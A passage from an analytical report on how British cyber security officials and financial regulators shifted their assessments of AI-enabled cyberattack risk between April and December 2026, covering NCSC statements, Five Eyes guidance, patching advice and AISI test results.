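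The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, so the common suspicion that officials were helping to advertise its product is hard to believe. In the first week, though, officials relied mostly on Anthropic's own account, because AISI had not yet published its results.

The showcase speakers had their own reasons to stress some points over others. Babuta's centre works on the uses of AI as well as its dangers. Collier had criticised exaggerated talk of "sophisticated" attacks years earlier, which may have made him slower to accept that something had changed. Beaumont's institute is more important if models are dangerous, but its written conclusions were more cautious than the ministers' letter.

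The speakers also had a different audience. People at a security conference already know that companies should install patches, and can put "don't panic yet" in context. A bank's board might take the same words as permission to postpone an expensive upgrade, so officials who want boards to spend money have good reason to speak more bluntly than researchers talking to each other.

### The official position from June to December

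In May, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge of updates. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) blamed the surge on decades of "technical debt", the shortcuts and postponed repairs that build up in old software. The warning was still about preparation, and Babuta could have endorsed it.

Horne signed a more urgent statement in June with the heads of the other cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They predicted that new models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They thought AI would improve defence "over time" but was already making attacks faster and more complex. The American advisers had said something similar in April about who would benefit first.

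The agencies asked leaders to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for break-ins. They also urged organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier, as Babuta had. They acknowledged that these measures were not new. Their intelligence work may have given them better information than the public had, but they cited no attacks or figures, so outsiders could not judge how much of the urgency came from that information.

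By then, IMF economists were also describing the danger in more familiar terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) saw fast-growing risks to financial stability, but entirely new kinds of attack were not their main concern. Bailey remained among the most worried. Writing to G20 finance ministers in late August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, he called frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective", according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. He advised organisations to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once, a more specific danger than cracking the cyber world open and an easier one to plan for.

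In September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, publicly challenged the idea that AI helps attackers and defenders equally. He argued that attackers can automate their work more easily because they know at once whether an exploit has worked. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a mistake can shut down the system they are trying to protect. He concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

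Chismon's argument applies best to AI that acts on live systems, such as by changing a firewall's settings in the middle of the night. It applies less to Babuta's example, because a company can search its code and test a patch before touching anything that customers use. But somebody eventually has to install the patch on a live system, and Chismon's argument applies to that step.

The NCSC's annual review in November combined the gloomy and the hopeful views. Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Yet the agency believed that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can change them, though they would have to invest to benefit from this. So the NCSC expected attackers to gain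 first and defenders to be able to recover, consistent with Chismon's warning six weeks earlier.

The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Horne said much the same about attackers' methods, and blamed the danger on weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long. This seems closer to Collier's picture of existing crime done somewhat faster than to Bailey's remark in April.

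The agency's most dramatic forecast was also less precise than it sounded. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) announced "AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". According to Martin's November article, the review called it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028. A single attack of any severity would fulfil that forecast, whether it shut down a national power grid or only a water company's billing office.

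Martin reports in both articles that attacks had not increased in line with the number of flaws software makers were fixing. Officials were warning about a rise they expected but had not yet seen. They backed the warning with money, including £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The government also planned to consult on making technology companies liable for break-ins that their insecure products cause, which would put pressure on software makers as well as their customers.

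On 1 December, after two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its central judgement, that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British companies' networks. The NCSC was thinking especially of companies without the basic protections that the ministers had recommended in April. It did not say how large the proportion was. It also thought that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the test did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

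The practical advice had become stricter. The NCSC wanted organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", and warned that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It expected models that anyone can download to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. Many organisations that patch once a quarter cannot move to patching within hours, so for them the more useful advice was to disconnect systems that did not need to be online.

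British security officials moved towards the alarmed view between April and December, but only on some points. They became more worried about what the models could do and how soon it would matter, and by the autumn they expected attackers to benefit before defenders. The expected wave of attacks had still not appeared in November, so new test results explain much of the change in December. Officials still believed that defenders could have the advantage in the end, and most of their advice was the same as in April, with shorter deadlines.
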